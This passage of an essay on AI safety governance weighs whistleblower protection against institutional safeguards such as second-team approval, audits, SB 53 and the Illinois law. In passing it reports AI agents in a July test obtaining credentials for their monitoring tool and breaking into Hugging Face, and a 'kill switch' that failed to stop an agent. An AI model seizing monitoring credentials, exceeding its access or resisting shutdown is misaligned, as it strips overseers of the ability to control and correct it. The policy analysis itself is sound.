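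The July incident had some of this problem. The monitoring tool gave a warning, but the next layer was a person, who decided the test could continue. The agents later obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, so one failure threatened another layer. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

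Redundancy might mean that managers can't shorten a safety test unless a second team, with no stake in the launch date, agrees. The engineer wouldn't have to be brave then, because asking for the second team's approval would be routine.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures could add the kind of layers Robinson wants, but OpenAI would still decide when they were good enough.

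One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that engineers understand fairly well how a reactor can melt down and can plan against the known causes, whereas AI developers keep discovering failures they hadn't thought of. Planning for perfection the first time may therefore not be possible in AI. According to C5N, Robinson is still working out how to put the idea into practice. Unforeseen failures are less of a problem for redundancy than for planning, because a second team can halt a test without knowing in advance what will go wrong.

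### The cost of heavy rules

Critics of strict regulation worry that it would slow useful work and protect the largest companies. In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power among a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models.

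Lau and colleagues mention that Hugging Face contained the July break-in with the help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A rule that made such models harder to get could have left Hugging Face less able to defend itself against an American company's agents.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "distraction", though he also said unsafe labs should shut down. Nvidia would lose a lot of money from a slowdown because it sells most of the chips that AI companies use. Huang may still be right, but his argument would be more convincing if people without that financial interest also made it.

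Whether regulation favors large firms depends heavily on the rule. The strictest duties in the Illinois law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller companies avoid those costs. A requirement to get government approval for every advanced model would be more likely to entrench the largest companies, since they can afford lawyers and can wait a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that they could accept its costs, but doesn't show whether they also hoped to burden their rivals.

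Rules can also be wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence first. But the law's incident reports did not include the most informative incident of its first year, so the law will be slow to produce the evidence lawmakers are waiting for.

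Requiring approval from a second team inside the company would avoid much of this delay. If that team took two days to agree that six days of testing was enough, the launch would slip by two days. If it insisted on the full eight weeks, the delay would be much longer but also much easier to justify.

### Whether one can replace the other

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Sonia Katyal argued that legislators were reluctant to act on discrimination by algorithms, so it made sense to look also to codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. On this view, individual action inside companies can partly substitute for action by the state.

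Even her examples depended on institutions. Christopher Wylie revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. He risked a lawsuit for breaking his non-disclosure agreements. His disclosure led to several federal inquiries, but it would have been only a news story without officials who could open them.

Institutions depend on insiders just as much. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but lawmakers removed outside audits before the governor signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, concludes that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state receives confidential summaries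 of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, as O'Melveny explains, but the companies write those summaries themselves.

Suppose insiders report half of all broken commitments and officials act effectively on half of those reports. A quarter of broken commitments then lead to effective action. If insiders reported all of them but officials did no better, the share would rise to half. If both rates rose moderately, to three quarters, the share would be 56%. Putting all effort into either protecting whistleblowers or hiring regulators is therefore likely to be a poor use of it.

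Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a "force multiplier" for other rules. They suggest that an international programme could help to enforce agreements between countries on AI, because a government that broke its promise would have to worry that its own researchers might report it. That would matter a great deal for an agreement to slow AI development, which a country could otherwise break in secret. But a programme that works by strengthening other rules does little where there are none.

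The two kinds of safeguard can also weaken each other. Once a company has an auditor, employees may assume that the auditor will find any problems, and the auditor may take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Managers who fear an audit might also put less in writing. Illinois could reduce the first risk by expecting auditors to interview testers without a manager present during every audit.

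The engineer's case illustrates how institutional safeguards depend on individual action. Suppose the framework promised eight weeks of testing. Unless the engineer reports the breach, California's attorney general has no particular reason to ask about the tests, and an Illinois auditor might discover it in 2028. After a report, the attorney general can demand an explanation within days.

If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, even an engineer and an auditor working together may fail until a minimum testing standard exists.
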